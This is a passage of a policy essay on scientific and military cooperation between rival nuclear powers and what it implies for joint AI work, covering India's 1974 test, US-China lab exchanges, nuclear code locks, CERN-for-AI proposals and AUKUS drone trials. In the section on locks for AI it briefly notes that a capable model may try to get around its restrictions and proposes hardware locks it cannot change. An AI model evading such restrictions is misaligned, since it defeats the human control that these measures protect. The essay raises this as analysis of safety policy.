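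India proved Molotov right in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device using plutonium separated from the fuel of a research reactor. Canada had given India the reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes. After the test, held under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May, India called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said that it had kept its promise, which did not define "peaceful". Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began to agree on common restrictions. The test also gave Pakistan another reason to speed up work on its own bomb.

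India might have built a bomb without help, so its case alone cannot show how much the help mattered. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, looked for a wider pattern in the IAEA's technical aid. They separated projects on the nuclear fuel cycle (making reactor fuel and dealing with it after use) from projects in fields such as medicine. Their statistical models compared countries over time and controlled for other influences on whether a state seeks nuclear weapons. Countries that received fuel-cycle aid were more likely to have weapons programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) had found a similar pattern in more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000.

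These studies cannot fully separate the effect of civilian nuclear help from the motives for seeking it. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, and may hide that aim from researchers and the IAEA. Statistical controls for wealth or dangerous neighbours only partly solve this. Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power have not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons. Civilian programmes make weapons work technically easier, but they also make it easier for others to detect the work and to punish it by cutting off the foreign fuel a country depends on.

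Still, the sceptics' argument holds even if civilian aid is not the main cause of proliferation, because a recipient can use the aid for weapons after its intentions change, as India did. The best argument for technical aid is that donors can limit it to subjects such as cancer treatment, where the equipment is of little use to a bomb designer. That choice is harder with AI, because a method for training a better medical model may also train a better targeting model.

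### Did science or politics come first?

Scientists from hostile countries often begin working together just as their governments are making peace, so people can easily credit the science for improvements in relations that came from politics. Apollo-Soyuz began at the Moscow summit where Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, and American space cooperation with Russia expanded only after the Soviet Union dissolved.

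The exchanges between the United States and China before they opened diplomatic relations in 1979 are a good test because the order of events is clear. China and the Soviet Union had fought on their border in 1969, and both Mao Zedong and Nixon wanted a counterweight to Moscow. Two American biologists visited China in May 1971, but Mao had already signalled his interest by inviting an American table tennis team. Nixon went to Beijing in February 1972. In an article for *The Foreign Service Journal* that favours renewed cooperation, Yanliang Pan writes that this visit made scientific exchange possible.

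In September 1972 Premier Zhou Enlai told the physicist Zhang Wenyu to set up a national programme in high-energy physics. Two months later Zhang visited the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in California. From 1973 Chinese scientists regularly visited American laboratories, which also helped them design a large particle accelerator. But diplomatic progress was slow for several years because the two governments disagreed about Taiwan. They settled the question in 1978, again mostly because both feared the Soviet Union. They signed their science agreement in January 1979, after normalising relations.

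The exchanges probably made normalisation more useful to both sides, and by 1978 each side had people who knew how to work with the other. But scientific exchanges could not settle who governed Taiwan. These dates fit the rival explanation that political thaws cause scientific cooperation better than they fit the proposal.

Pan credits American engagement with much of China's shift from opposing nuclear export limits to supporting them. China had defied such limits in the 1960s and later exported nuclear material without international inspection. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and later signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When the United States learned in 1996 that a Chinese company had sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are used in uranium enrichment centrifuges, it insisted on stricter controls before American companies could sell reactors to China. American experts then advised Chinese officials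 on the rules. Some of the scientific contacts led to visits to weapons laboratories.

As with the space station, a government changed its export policy because it wanted the technology on offer. The scientists helped by teaching officials the skills needed to carry out the new policy. Some of these officials had spent months or years at American laboratories. Trust may have contributed, but Washington did not rely on it and made the trade conditional on Chinese commitments.

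The cooperation ended when rivalry returned. In 2018 the United States heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China, citing theft and the risk that China's military would use the technology. American prosecutors had charged Chinese hackers with breaking into the reactor company Westinghouse while it was negotiating a legal transfer of its designs. China kept what it had learned, and Pan points out that it now uses the export control system it built with American help to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths.

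### American and Chinese AI researchers

American and Chinese scientists do a good deal of AI research together without an agreement between their governments. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023*, the number of AI publications with authors from both countries roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, though it grew only 2.1% in the last year of that period. No other pair of countries produced as many. *WIRED* examined the 5,290 papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 141 of them, or about 3%, had authors from institutions in both countries. In 2024, the figure was 134 of 4,497.

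Relations between the two governments got much worse during the years when co-authorship grew fastest. The papers can't have caused that, and perhaps they softened it a little. But if ordinary scientific contact had a large effect on military suspicion, that effect would be easier to see in AI than in most fields. Most co-authors are university researchers with no part in military planning, and people usually publish together because they already know each other, often from graduate school.

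The US and Chinese governments have meanwhile narrowed their own cooperation. Their 1979 science agreement lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. In December 2024 they renewed it for five years, but limited it to basic research between government agencies and added rules on sharing data and protecting researchers. The State Department said the renewed agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists what Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September. The list includes the AI dialogue and the incident channel, but no joint AI research.

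The European Union has chosen similar subjects. Dang (2026), in *China, EU pushing ahead on joint research despite trade tensions*, reports a research agreement with China for 2025 to 2027 that covers climate and agriculture. These are reasonable subjects, and governments seem to prefer them because a dispute over them would do little harm. For the same reason, agreeing to study them tells neither side much about the other's military plans.

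American law also makes joint AI work difficult. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models and of the machines that make those chips. It has loosened and tightened the rules several times since, most recently tightening them in November 2026. A shared laboratory in Beijing could therefore need a licence for its computers. One in California could get hardware more easily, but it could break the law by showing a Chinese colleague controlled technical information, because the United States treats that as an export even when it happens inside the country.

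The rules generally exempt research intended for publication, so a joint paper on machine-learning theory is legal. Problems arise when the work involves unpublished technology or a partner on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which requires American exporters to obtain special licences. In March 2025 the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the list. The academy had hosted the 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from both countries agreed on "red lines".

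The Wolf Amendment, often cited as another barrier, forbids NASA and the White House science office to spend money on bilateral cooperation with China without specific legal authority or an advance certification that the work poses no security risk. Congress adopted it in 2011 at the urging of Representative Frank Wolf and has renewed it in annual spending laws. It does not apply to universities using money from other sources, or to most of the agencies that fund AI research. Its largest effect has been in space, where it reinforced China's exclusion from the International Space Station, and China has since built its own station.

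Supporters of these barriers can cite India's 1974 nuclear test. They think the United States should not supply technology whose military use it cannot control, which is a strong argument for restricting advanced chips. The argument is weaker for research that both countries would publish anyway. Restricting that research protects few secrets, and it reduces American laboratories' contact with Chinese scientists at a time when outsiders find it hard to tell what those scientists are working on.

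### A CERN for AI

CERN is the usual model for a larger project. European governments founded it in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them. Its convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. West German scientists could work there with French and British ones less than ten years after the Second World War, although their governments were already becoming allies.

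Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ mainly in what the laboratory would do and whom it would admit. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European laboratory for powerful and trustworthy AI. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years and could bring in partners such as Britain, Canada and Switzerland. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, considers a worldwide project that would research only AI safety. It warns that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most capable models, and that those companies may refuse to let outsiders study the models.

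Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), proposing that one secure international laboratory develop the most advanced AI while member states prohibit everyone else from doing so. Unlike CERN, the laboratory would have to keep its most important results secret. The plan would also require the United States and China to give up their own leading programmes. Countries willing to do that would already trust each other far more than the proposal for joint AI development assumes.

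*AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), a policy paper from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, draws on 714 documents from the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO to argue that countries should cooperate in specific areas without first agreeing on broad principles. The history of ITER and the space station supports this, since their members never had to agree on much beyond the project itself. But policy documents mostly record what governments are prepared to endorse, and neither Russia nor China is a member of the OECD or NATO.

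### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has created the largest new institution for civilian AI cooperation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Xinhua reported on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify the agreement and that the organisation had 38 founding members. A council of members will make decisions, and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out.

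SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO's priorities, which include training, joint research, shared open-source software and matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it. Most members have limited AI industries, so much of the joint research may consist of Chinese experts helping other members use Chinese systems. This could be valuable to Laos or Zambia, but it would resemble Atoms for Peace more than ITER, where several members could build the machine's most difficult parts.

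The table shows which nuclear-armed states these arrangements include. North Korea is in none of them.

| Arrangement | Nuclear-armed states | Would rivals do joint AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| **US-China science agreement, as renewed in 2024** | United States, China | No, because it leaves out AI |
| **European CERN for AI (proposed)** | France, and Britain if it joined | No, the two are allies |
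| **Worldwide safety project or single secure laboratory (proposed)** | Any that agreed to join | Yes, if both the United States and China took part |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | China, Russia and Pakistan, among the 37 members that SESEC names | Not yet, since these three are partners |

India chose not to join the Chinese organisation. Its membership would have made the organisation a better test, because India has fought wars with both China and Pakistan. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, suggests that security concerns and ties to other countries may explain why India stayed out, and warns that staying out could reduce its influence over AI rules.

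Countries may soon find it harder to work with both China and the United States. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both the Chinese and American camps. If Washington enforces that choice, governments such as Brazil's or Indonesia's would have to choose between American and Chinese engineers for projects that might have included both.

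## Sharing nuclear safety technology

If a Russian or Chinese warhead exploded by accident, officers there might mistake the explosion for an American attack and retaliate. Thieves could sell a stolen warhead, and a mutinous crew could fire one without orders. The United States would therefore be safer if its rivals had safer weapons, and it has sometimes helped them make their weapons safer. This cooperation comes closer to joint military work than the space station or ITER did, because the engineers had to discuss the weapons themselves.

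The United States has also refused such help. A politician who approves it must explain to voters why the country is improving an enemy's arsenal. An engineer who explains how a lock fits inside a warhead may reveal how the warhead works. A country with safer weapons may also feel able to keep more of them ready to fire. If a lock cuts the risk of unauthorised use by 80% for each ready weapon, and the owner responds by keeping ten times as many ready, the total risk doubles. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American officials saw this danger as a reason not to share locks with Pakistan.

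### Locks and flight sensors

In 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos, visited an air base in West Germany and saw aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs with one young American soldier on guard. He asked engineers at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, to work on a lock for the bombs. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

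According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on weapons design, two people must enter different codes at nearly the same time to unlock a permissive action link, so nobody can arm the weapon alone. The crew also needs authorisation from a higher command. In newer versions, designers encrypt some of the settings the warhead needs to detonate properly, so a thief who bypassed the link would still lack them.

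An environmental sensing device needs no code and keeps a weapon from firing until sensors register the conditions of a real flight. A missile warhead, for example, accelerates strongly, becomes weightless, then decelerates sharply as it re-enters the atmosphere, a sequence it would not go through if it fell off a crane or burned in a truck. American designers added such a device to the second version of the W-25, a warhead for an air-to-air rocket, according to computer.rip's *nuclear safety* (2023).

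Modern designs combine the two. Citizendium's *Weak link-strong link* describes a strong casing around the firing parts, with switches called strong links that respond only to particular signals. These signals are authorisation from higher command, the crew's commands and readings from the flight sensors, and all of them must arrive. Designers also include weak links, which fail early in a fire or crash and disable the weapon before the strong links can fail.

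Locks on nuclear weapons work only if their owners use them properly. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. A state that gave a lock to its rival would have little hope of finding out how the rival used it, since Americans could not settle this dispute about their own missiles.

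### Ideas and know-how

States are usually thought to withhold this kind of help because it could hurt them politically or spread weapons technology. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that the complexity of the technology also matters. A state can share a simple device by describing the idea, and the rival's engineers can build their own version. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, which people pass on through repeated contact rather than in documents. For example, an engineer may need to learn from experience how to bury a lock so deep in a warhead that nobody can bypass it, without making the weapon fail when its owner wants it to work.

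To share the know-how behind complex nuclear safety technology, scientists have to talk at length about weapons without giving away secrets. They need to trust their counterparts not to keep pressing for more, and Ding thinks this trust comes from having worked together before. Ding therefore expects complex safety technology to pass only between countries whose engineers already know each other, and tests this theory on four cases using archives and interviews.

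Between 1961 and 1963, the United States shared the idea of the permissive action link, a code lock for nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union, but not the hardware. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the new locks in a speech at the University of Michigan in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet forces later had code locks too, though it is hard to say how much American hints contributed to them.

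The United States withheld more advanced safety technology from China between 1990 and 1999, and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003. Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might seize one. They gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its sites, but not American code locks. Pakistan later said it had developed its own.

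In the fourth case, the United States shared complex technology with Russia from 1994 to 2007 under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement. *Technical Cooperation in U.S.-China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) lists projects on storing warheads safely, responding to accidents, detecting tampering and studying how explosives age. The list does not include code locks, so Russia did not simply receive what China and Pakistan had been refused.

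The table compares the cases. The ratings of political cost and proliferation risk are rough, and Ding might rate some of them differently.

| Case | Technology | Earlier contact between engineers | Political cost | Proliferation risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union, 1961–63** | Simple | Little | High | Low | Shared |
| **China, 1990–99** | Complex | Some | Moderate to high | Moderate | Withheld |
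| **Pakistan, 1998–2003** | Complex | Almost none | High, then lower after 2001 | High | Withheld |
| **Russia, 1994–2007** | Complex | Extensive | Low | Low | Shared |

The Soviet case is the best evidence that political risk is not the whole explanation, because Kennedy's government shared the idea during some of the worst years of the Cold War. But giving a speech is much less politically risky than delivering equipment, so the technology's simplicity may have helped partly by keeping that risk low. RAND credits earlier engagement for the success with the Soviet Union. In Ding's theory, such engagement would have mattered much more for Russia in the 1990s than for a simple lock in 1962.

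Pakistan is a poor test, since all three explanations predict a refusal. American officials also had a legal reason for caution, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help any other state make nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is not a recognised power. The comparison between Russia and China, both recognised powers, is therefore the main evidence for choosing among the explanations.

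Recipients can also refuse safety technology. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden backdoor that would let the United States disable their weapons in a war. They could not easily have ruled this out, because a donor would want to keep secret the same parts that could hide a backdoor. Sharing only the idea avoids this problem, since the recipient builds the device. American and Russian engineers took a similar approach to a more complex system, equipment for monitoring stored warheads. According to Pregenzer, a Russian institute built the equipment entirely from Russian technology, and engineers from Sandia helped evaluate the design and test results. The project stopped in December 2008, just before a planned test of the whole system.

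### Russian and American weapons scientists

American and Soviet weapons scientists worked together on the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988, but regular contact between their laboratories began in 1992. The Soviet Union had just dissolved, its weapons scientists were short of money, and Washington feared that they would sell their knowledge or that someone would steal nuclear material. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, visited its Russian counterpart in 1992. The scientists first collaborated on physics experiments and later on protecting nuclear material. The two governments signed the warhead safety agreement in December 1994.

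This order of events fits Ding's theory, but politics had changed first. The Russian government wanted American money, and the US Congress was paying through the Nunn-Lugar programme to secure a former enemy's weapons. Hecker also thinks it helped that the two sides worked as peers, each having conducted hundreds of nuclear tests.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the two countries ended most of their joint work on nuclear security, and in 2016 Russia suspended their agreement on nuclear research. By then the scientists had known each other for more than twenty years. Their work had made nuclear material harder to steal, but it had not given them enough influence to keep their governments cooperating.

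### Agnew at Lop Nur

The Chinese contacts began earlier. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces them to a Chinese scientific delegation's visit to Los Alamos in July 1978. One of its members, the physicist Yang Fujia, had ties to China's weapons programme that few people knew about, even in China. In 1980 Agnew, who had left Los Alamos to run General Atomics, gave a talk at Yang's university in Shanghai. Yang invited him back, and Agnew accepted on condition that he could see Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site. Some accounts place the Lop Nur visit in 1980, but Hecker dates it to 1982 and says Agnew was the first Westerner to go there.

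Agnew walked through the tunnels, watched workers drill, and took home rock samples so that Los Alamos could study how the ground carried the shock of an explosion. His hosts asked many questions about American weapons, and he said he told them very little. They also asked for help with permissive action links, and he passed the request to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help.

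Agnew thought this very short-sighted, and the legal argument looks weak. The treaty forbids handing over nuclear weapons or control of them to anyone, but its ban on helping a state make them applies only to states it doesn't recognize as nuclear powers. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough to be recognized as one. The officials may have had other reasons, including American secrecy law.

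In June 1990 five Americans visited Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Three were associated with intelligence analysis, and Hecker writes that their Chinese hosts knew that only two were full-fledged weapons scientists from Los Alamos. Both sides evidently hoped to learn something. But the Department of Energy refused when a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada test site in 1994.

Hecker's team concluded that year that China relied mainly on strict procedures to keep its warheads safe. The weapons apparently lacked both insensitive explosives, which are harder to set off in a fire or crash, and one-point safety, a design that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the explosive accidentally detonates at a single point. The team thought that Russia might already have helped China with permissive action links. If so, the American refusal had not kept the technology from China. Russia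 had shared it within two or three years of renewed contact, though Soviet engineers had also helped start China's bomb programme in the 1950s.

In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, where the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) designs nuclear weapons. They found their hosts candid and eager to work together. The hosts said they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety. The visitors learned a good deal about Chinese safety practices, but they did not learn from their hosts that the CAEP was carrying out a test that Friday (Hecker 2026). According to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, the test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later enabled China to put several on one missile.

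### Limits from Washington

After the visit, Hecker recommended starting with subjects that included scientific research, the protection of nuclear material and warhead safety, in which the Chinese had shown particular interest. But the State Department limited the first projects to non-proliferation and safeguards, meaning methods of accounting for nuclear material so that nobody can divert it. Officials from six agencies supervised the work, and the Department of Energy brought in more laboratories. China added civilian institutes, and Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons designers.

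The two countries began workshops in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they demonstrated a complete system for protecting and counting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. Hecker hoped this work would build enough trust for them to move on to warhead safety, a process similar to the one Ding describes.

But Hecker's account also counts against Ding's argument. American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting since the 1980s, the Chinese had asked for help, and the director of Los Alamos wanted to give it. The scientists seem to have trusted each other enough to begin. Officials held them back because they worried about espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Those worries sound like political cost and proliferation risk. The warhead agreement with Russia came less than three years after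 the first regular laboratory visits.

Ding could fairly reply that the number of years matters less than what the scientists did in them. Russians and Americans ran experiments together, while the Chinese and Americans mostly exchanged visits. But governments decided who could run experiments. Most plausibly, politics determines whether engineers can get to know each other, and their contacts then affect how much they can share. Sharing complex technology would then require earlier contact, but that contact would not be enough to overcome a government's objections.

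### The Cox report

In 1995 a Chinese informant approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American submarine missile warhead. Three years later the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. The committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In a report completed in January 1999, it concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads and could use it in its next generation of missiles. The committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory exchanges to gather intelligence (Brandt and Hecker 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*).

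In March *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but a judge had him held in solitary confinement because he had copied restricted files. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him when he was released. The newspaper later admitted faults in its coverage. Hecker thinks "mishandling" is too mild a word for what Lee did, but writes that nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

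A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified information on several American warheads by spying, and that this had probably sped up parts of its programme. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, because they might help with safety and non-proliferation.

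Hecker responds to the charge by saying that the exchange programme dealt with protecting nuclear material, not with weapons technology. The informant appeared in 1995, before the programme's first joint project, so the programme can hardly have been the source of the W-88 information. The dates do not rule out earlier visits as the source, such as the 1988 visit to Los Alamos by Yu Min, the father of China's hydrogen bomb. Hecker was director of Los Alamos at the time and is defending his own laboratory.

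Hecker's account also contains a more serious objection to the exchanges than anything Cox could prove. He thinks the Chinese were less interested in particular American secrets than in how Americans organised weapons research. The CAEP later rebuilt itself along similar lines, with powerful computers, large experimental facilities and its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students by the end of 2021. Scientists who had trained in the West brought back habits such as checking computer codes against experiments. Such tacit knowledge can make a weapons programme more capable as well as safer.

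China learned from American universities, published research and Russian weapons laboratories as well as from the laboratory exchanges, and it was still cooperating with the Russian laboratories in 2020. Ending the American programme therefore did little to stop the learning, and it deprived Americans of one of their few views into the Chinese weapons complex. This is the strongest part of Hecker's defence, but it does not show that wider exchanges on warhead safety would have been harmless, because the United States never allowed them.

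### Two conditions and a university

After the Cox report, the Chinese government broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the CAEP, told Hecker that he wanted to resume contact. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, insisted that a senior American official first state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The Obama administration did not provide the statement either.

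The condition is less petty than it may seem, because the Cox report had humiliated people in China as well. Many Chinese believed its claim that the country's weapons pioneers had relied on stolen secrets, and some of the scientists felt even their families believed it. This kind of humiliation plays little part in Ding's theory or its rivals. The scientists on both sides wanted to work together, and Hu thought they could avoid classified subjects.

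The United States and China continued to cooperate through civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. They also planned the nuclear security centre outside Beijing where American and Chinese experts met in July 2026. Pregenzer notes that the centre's test facilities would largely follow Sandia's. Hecker believes Chinese weapons sites benefited from this civilian work but is unsure how much of it they adopted.

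Hecker had moved to Stanford University in 2005, where he could meet Chinese weapons scientists without officially involving the American laboratories. He and Larry Brandt ran a programme with them from 2014 to 2020 on smuggled nuclear material, "dirty bombs", North Korea's weapons and the risks of civilian nuclear power. The participants concentrated on threats and on what a security system should be able to do, partly to avoid giving away technology and partly because Brandt and Hecker thought China could by then build whatever equipment it considered essential. They worked through hypothetical attacks, which let students and younger experts take part.

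The Covid pandemic interrupted the programme in early 2020. Brandt and Hecker count the professional relationships among its main results, and Hecker writes that both sides passed what they learned to their governments. He also admits that his assessments of North Korea had little effect on American policy. In 2020, Brad Roberts, an American nuclear policy expert, similarly concluded that semi-official nuclear talks with China had improved understanding of doctrine and terminology without much reducing mistrust.

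### A permissive action link for AI

Supporters of AI cooperation often cite permissive action links, a nuclear safety device that the United States shared with the Soviet Union to its own benefit, since it became safer as a result. RAND draws this comparison but warns that American help might also make Chinese AI more capable. Many methods for making AI safer also make it more useful, whereas permissive action links did not increase a bomb's explosive power.

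RAND discusses three such methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into computers. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study how a model's internal parts produce its output. The table sorts the three methods by the two qualities that made the early lock easy to share.

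| Method | How simple to share | How much capability it carries |
|---|---|---|
| **Human feedback** | Simple in outline and already public; doing it well takes experience | A lot, because it makes a model better at following whatever instructions or values its developer chooses |
| **Dangerous-capability evaluations** | Fairly simple, though experts must know how to bring out a model's hidden abilities | Some, because a developer can train a model on the test tasks |
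| **Mechanistic interpretability** | Hard, because researchers need specialised tools and practice | Usually little, but a few discoveries have inspired more efficient models |

None of them matches the 1962 lock. Human feedback is the easiest to describe, but there is little left to share except the details that improve performance. Sharing interpretability methods would require the sustained contact Ding describes, and the benefits to a rival are hard to predict. Evaluations come closest, if a state explains which dangers it tests for and how but keeps the test tasks secret.

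Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes a test for what to share. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to have it. The test is a sensible rule of thumb, but nobody can measure safety so exactly, and the effect of sharing also depends on how the rival uses the safer model. If a technique cuts accidents per use by a quarter, total accidents will still rise when the rival uses the model more than a third more often. As with the locks for Pakistan, the greatest danger may come from the rival's new confidence in its system, especially if it then uses AI for military work it had considered too risky.

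RAND therefore considers non-technical subjects safer, such as how to report accidents or manage risk. Americans could learn from China about reporting, because Chinese rules already require developers to report certain incidents. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* goes further and suggests exchanging methods for preventing misalignment and keeping models inside secure environments. RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques anyway, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter. That is a reasonable argument for withholding techniques that companies have kept secret, but a poor one for refusing to discuss those already published.

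Nuclear locks are also an imperfect comparison because a permissive action link only has to prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. AI systems can fail while authorised people are using them, and a capable model may try to get around its restrictions, which a weapon does not do. Anyone with a copy of a model can also try to remove its safeguards, whereas a bomb thief has to work on a single device that may destroy itself.

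The closest AI equivalent would be a lock on which systems the model can control. For example, a state could require two officers to enter separate codes before any AI system can send commands to a missile unit, and put the lock in the unit's own equipment, where the model cannot change it. The idea is simple enough to describe in a speech, as McNaughton did with the nuclear lock, and sharing it would not make anyone's model more capable. Each country could build its own version, so it would not have to worry about foreign backdoors. Like the nuclear lock, it would be little evidence of a state's intentions, and officers could still defeat it by leaving the codes at zero.

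Sharing more complex methods would require people who can talk to each other. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written for Sandia, recommends that American national laboratories help run unofficial AI talks with China and bring more technical experts into them. The laboratories have the experience, but after the Cox report, other hosts may be easier for both governments to accept. AI researchers also need the laboratories less than weapons designers did, since many already know each other from universities and conferences.

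Sheehan thinks such talks can be useful without trust between the two governments. He expects American experts to be able to tell whether their Chinese counterparts have thought seriously about a danger, even if they cannot tell what China will do about it. Hecker's week in Mianyang supports both points. His team could judge how well the Chinese understood warhead safety, but did not know that China was testing a new warhead.

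## Joint development of military systems

The proposal's boldest idea is that nuclear-armed states could build military AI together. Allies already do. Partners such as India and Russia have jointly built weapons, but there is little public evidence that they have jointly built AI models. Since the 1950s, states that were rivals or soon became rivals have tried to share a bomb, a missile defense system and a warning system. Most of these attempts failed, and the one that worked lasted less than four weeks.

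### AI models on three countries' drones

In 2021, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a security partnership. Australia is the only one of the three without nuclear weapons. AUKUS is best known for the plan to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, but its second part, Pillar II, covers advanced technology, including AI.

The AUKUS partners held their first AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. Their drones searched for military vehicles, including British Challenger 2 tanks and an infantry vehicle from the former Eastern bloc (Forces News, 2023). If a new kind of vehicle appeared, engineers could retrain a model to recognise it and send the update to the other countries' drones. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2023), the partners retrained models in flight and used them on one another's aircraft. Defense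 Advancement's *AI & Autonomy Collaboration Advanced by AUKUS Trial* describes a later trial in which the partners looked for weaknesses in robotic vehicles and their sensors.

The work has since become more ambitious. In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled uncrewed systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled others off the American coast, according to the Australian Department of Defence. In March 2026, soldiers from the three countries flew up to six drones at once over Salisbury Plain in England, up from two in earlier exercises. The department's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) explains that an operator assigned an area and the swarm divided it up, scanned it and sent back images. The AI models got better at spotting targets in woodland as the teams repeatedly identified and confirmed targets. Engineers retrained the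 models in the field and shared them using common standards.

Nearly all of this information comes from the participating governments, which report successes but not error rates. One Australian soldier called the software "pretty simple". Still, the three countries have clearly developed military AI together and shared the results with each other, as the proposal recommends.

Joint development would be much more dangerous for rivals than for allies. Anyone with a copy of a target-recognition model can test camouflage against it until they find a pattern it misses. Australia and the United States accept that risk because they don't expect to fight each other. They had also shared intelligence since the early Cold War, so they trusted each other long before they developed AI together.

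### The British-French laboratory at Valduc

Britain and France test parts of their nuclear warheads in the same building but keep the results from each other. Under a treaty signed in November 2010, they share a laboratory at Valduc in eastern France. Scientists there use conventional explosives to compress materials found in a warhead, sometimes including a little plutonium, inside a sealed vessel. While the material briefly flows like a liquid, a machine photographs it with an X-ray flash lasting 60 billionths of a second. The scientists use the images to check the computer simulations they rely on to judge whether their warheads still work, so neither country needs to test a bomb.

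*10 Years of Cooperation Between France and the UK*, a brochure from the French atomic energy commission (CEA), explains how the two countries divide the work at Valduc. Mixed teams run the X-ray machine, the control room and the maintenance. Each country prepares its experiments in its own restricted hall and records its own data. The French site manager can inspect the British areas only if Britain agrees and the senior British manager comes along. France carried out the first experiment in October 2014. British engineers built a second X-ray machine at their own weapons laboratory in Aldermaston and began moving it to Valduc in 2020.

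The two governments chose this arrangement because they needed similar equipment at about the same time and could save money by sharing it. The brochure credits "mutual commitment and trust", but because of the restricted halls, neither country has to trust the other with its warhead designs. Rivals could copy the halls but would have less reason to, since the United States gains nothing by helping to pay for a machine that makes Chinese warheads more reliable.

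### India and Russia, China and their partners

India and Russia set up a company in 1998 to build the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile based on Russia's Oniks anti-ship missile. Russia supplied the engine, while India worked on guidance and launchers and gradually made more of the parts itself. India has used the missile in combat and sold it to the Philippines. The partnership has lasted because India wanted the technology, Russia's arms industry wanted the money, and neither country expected to fight the other. It is therefore weak evidence about what rivals could develop together.

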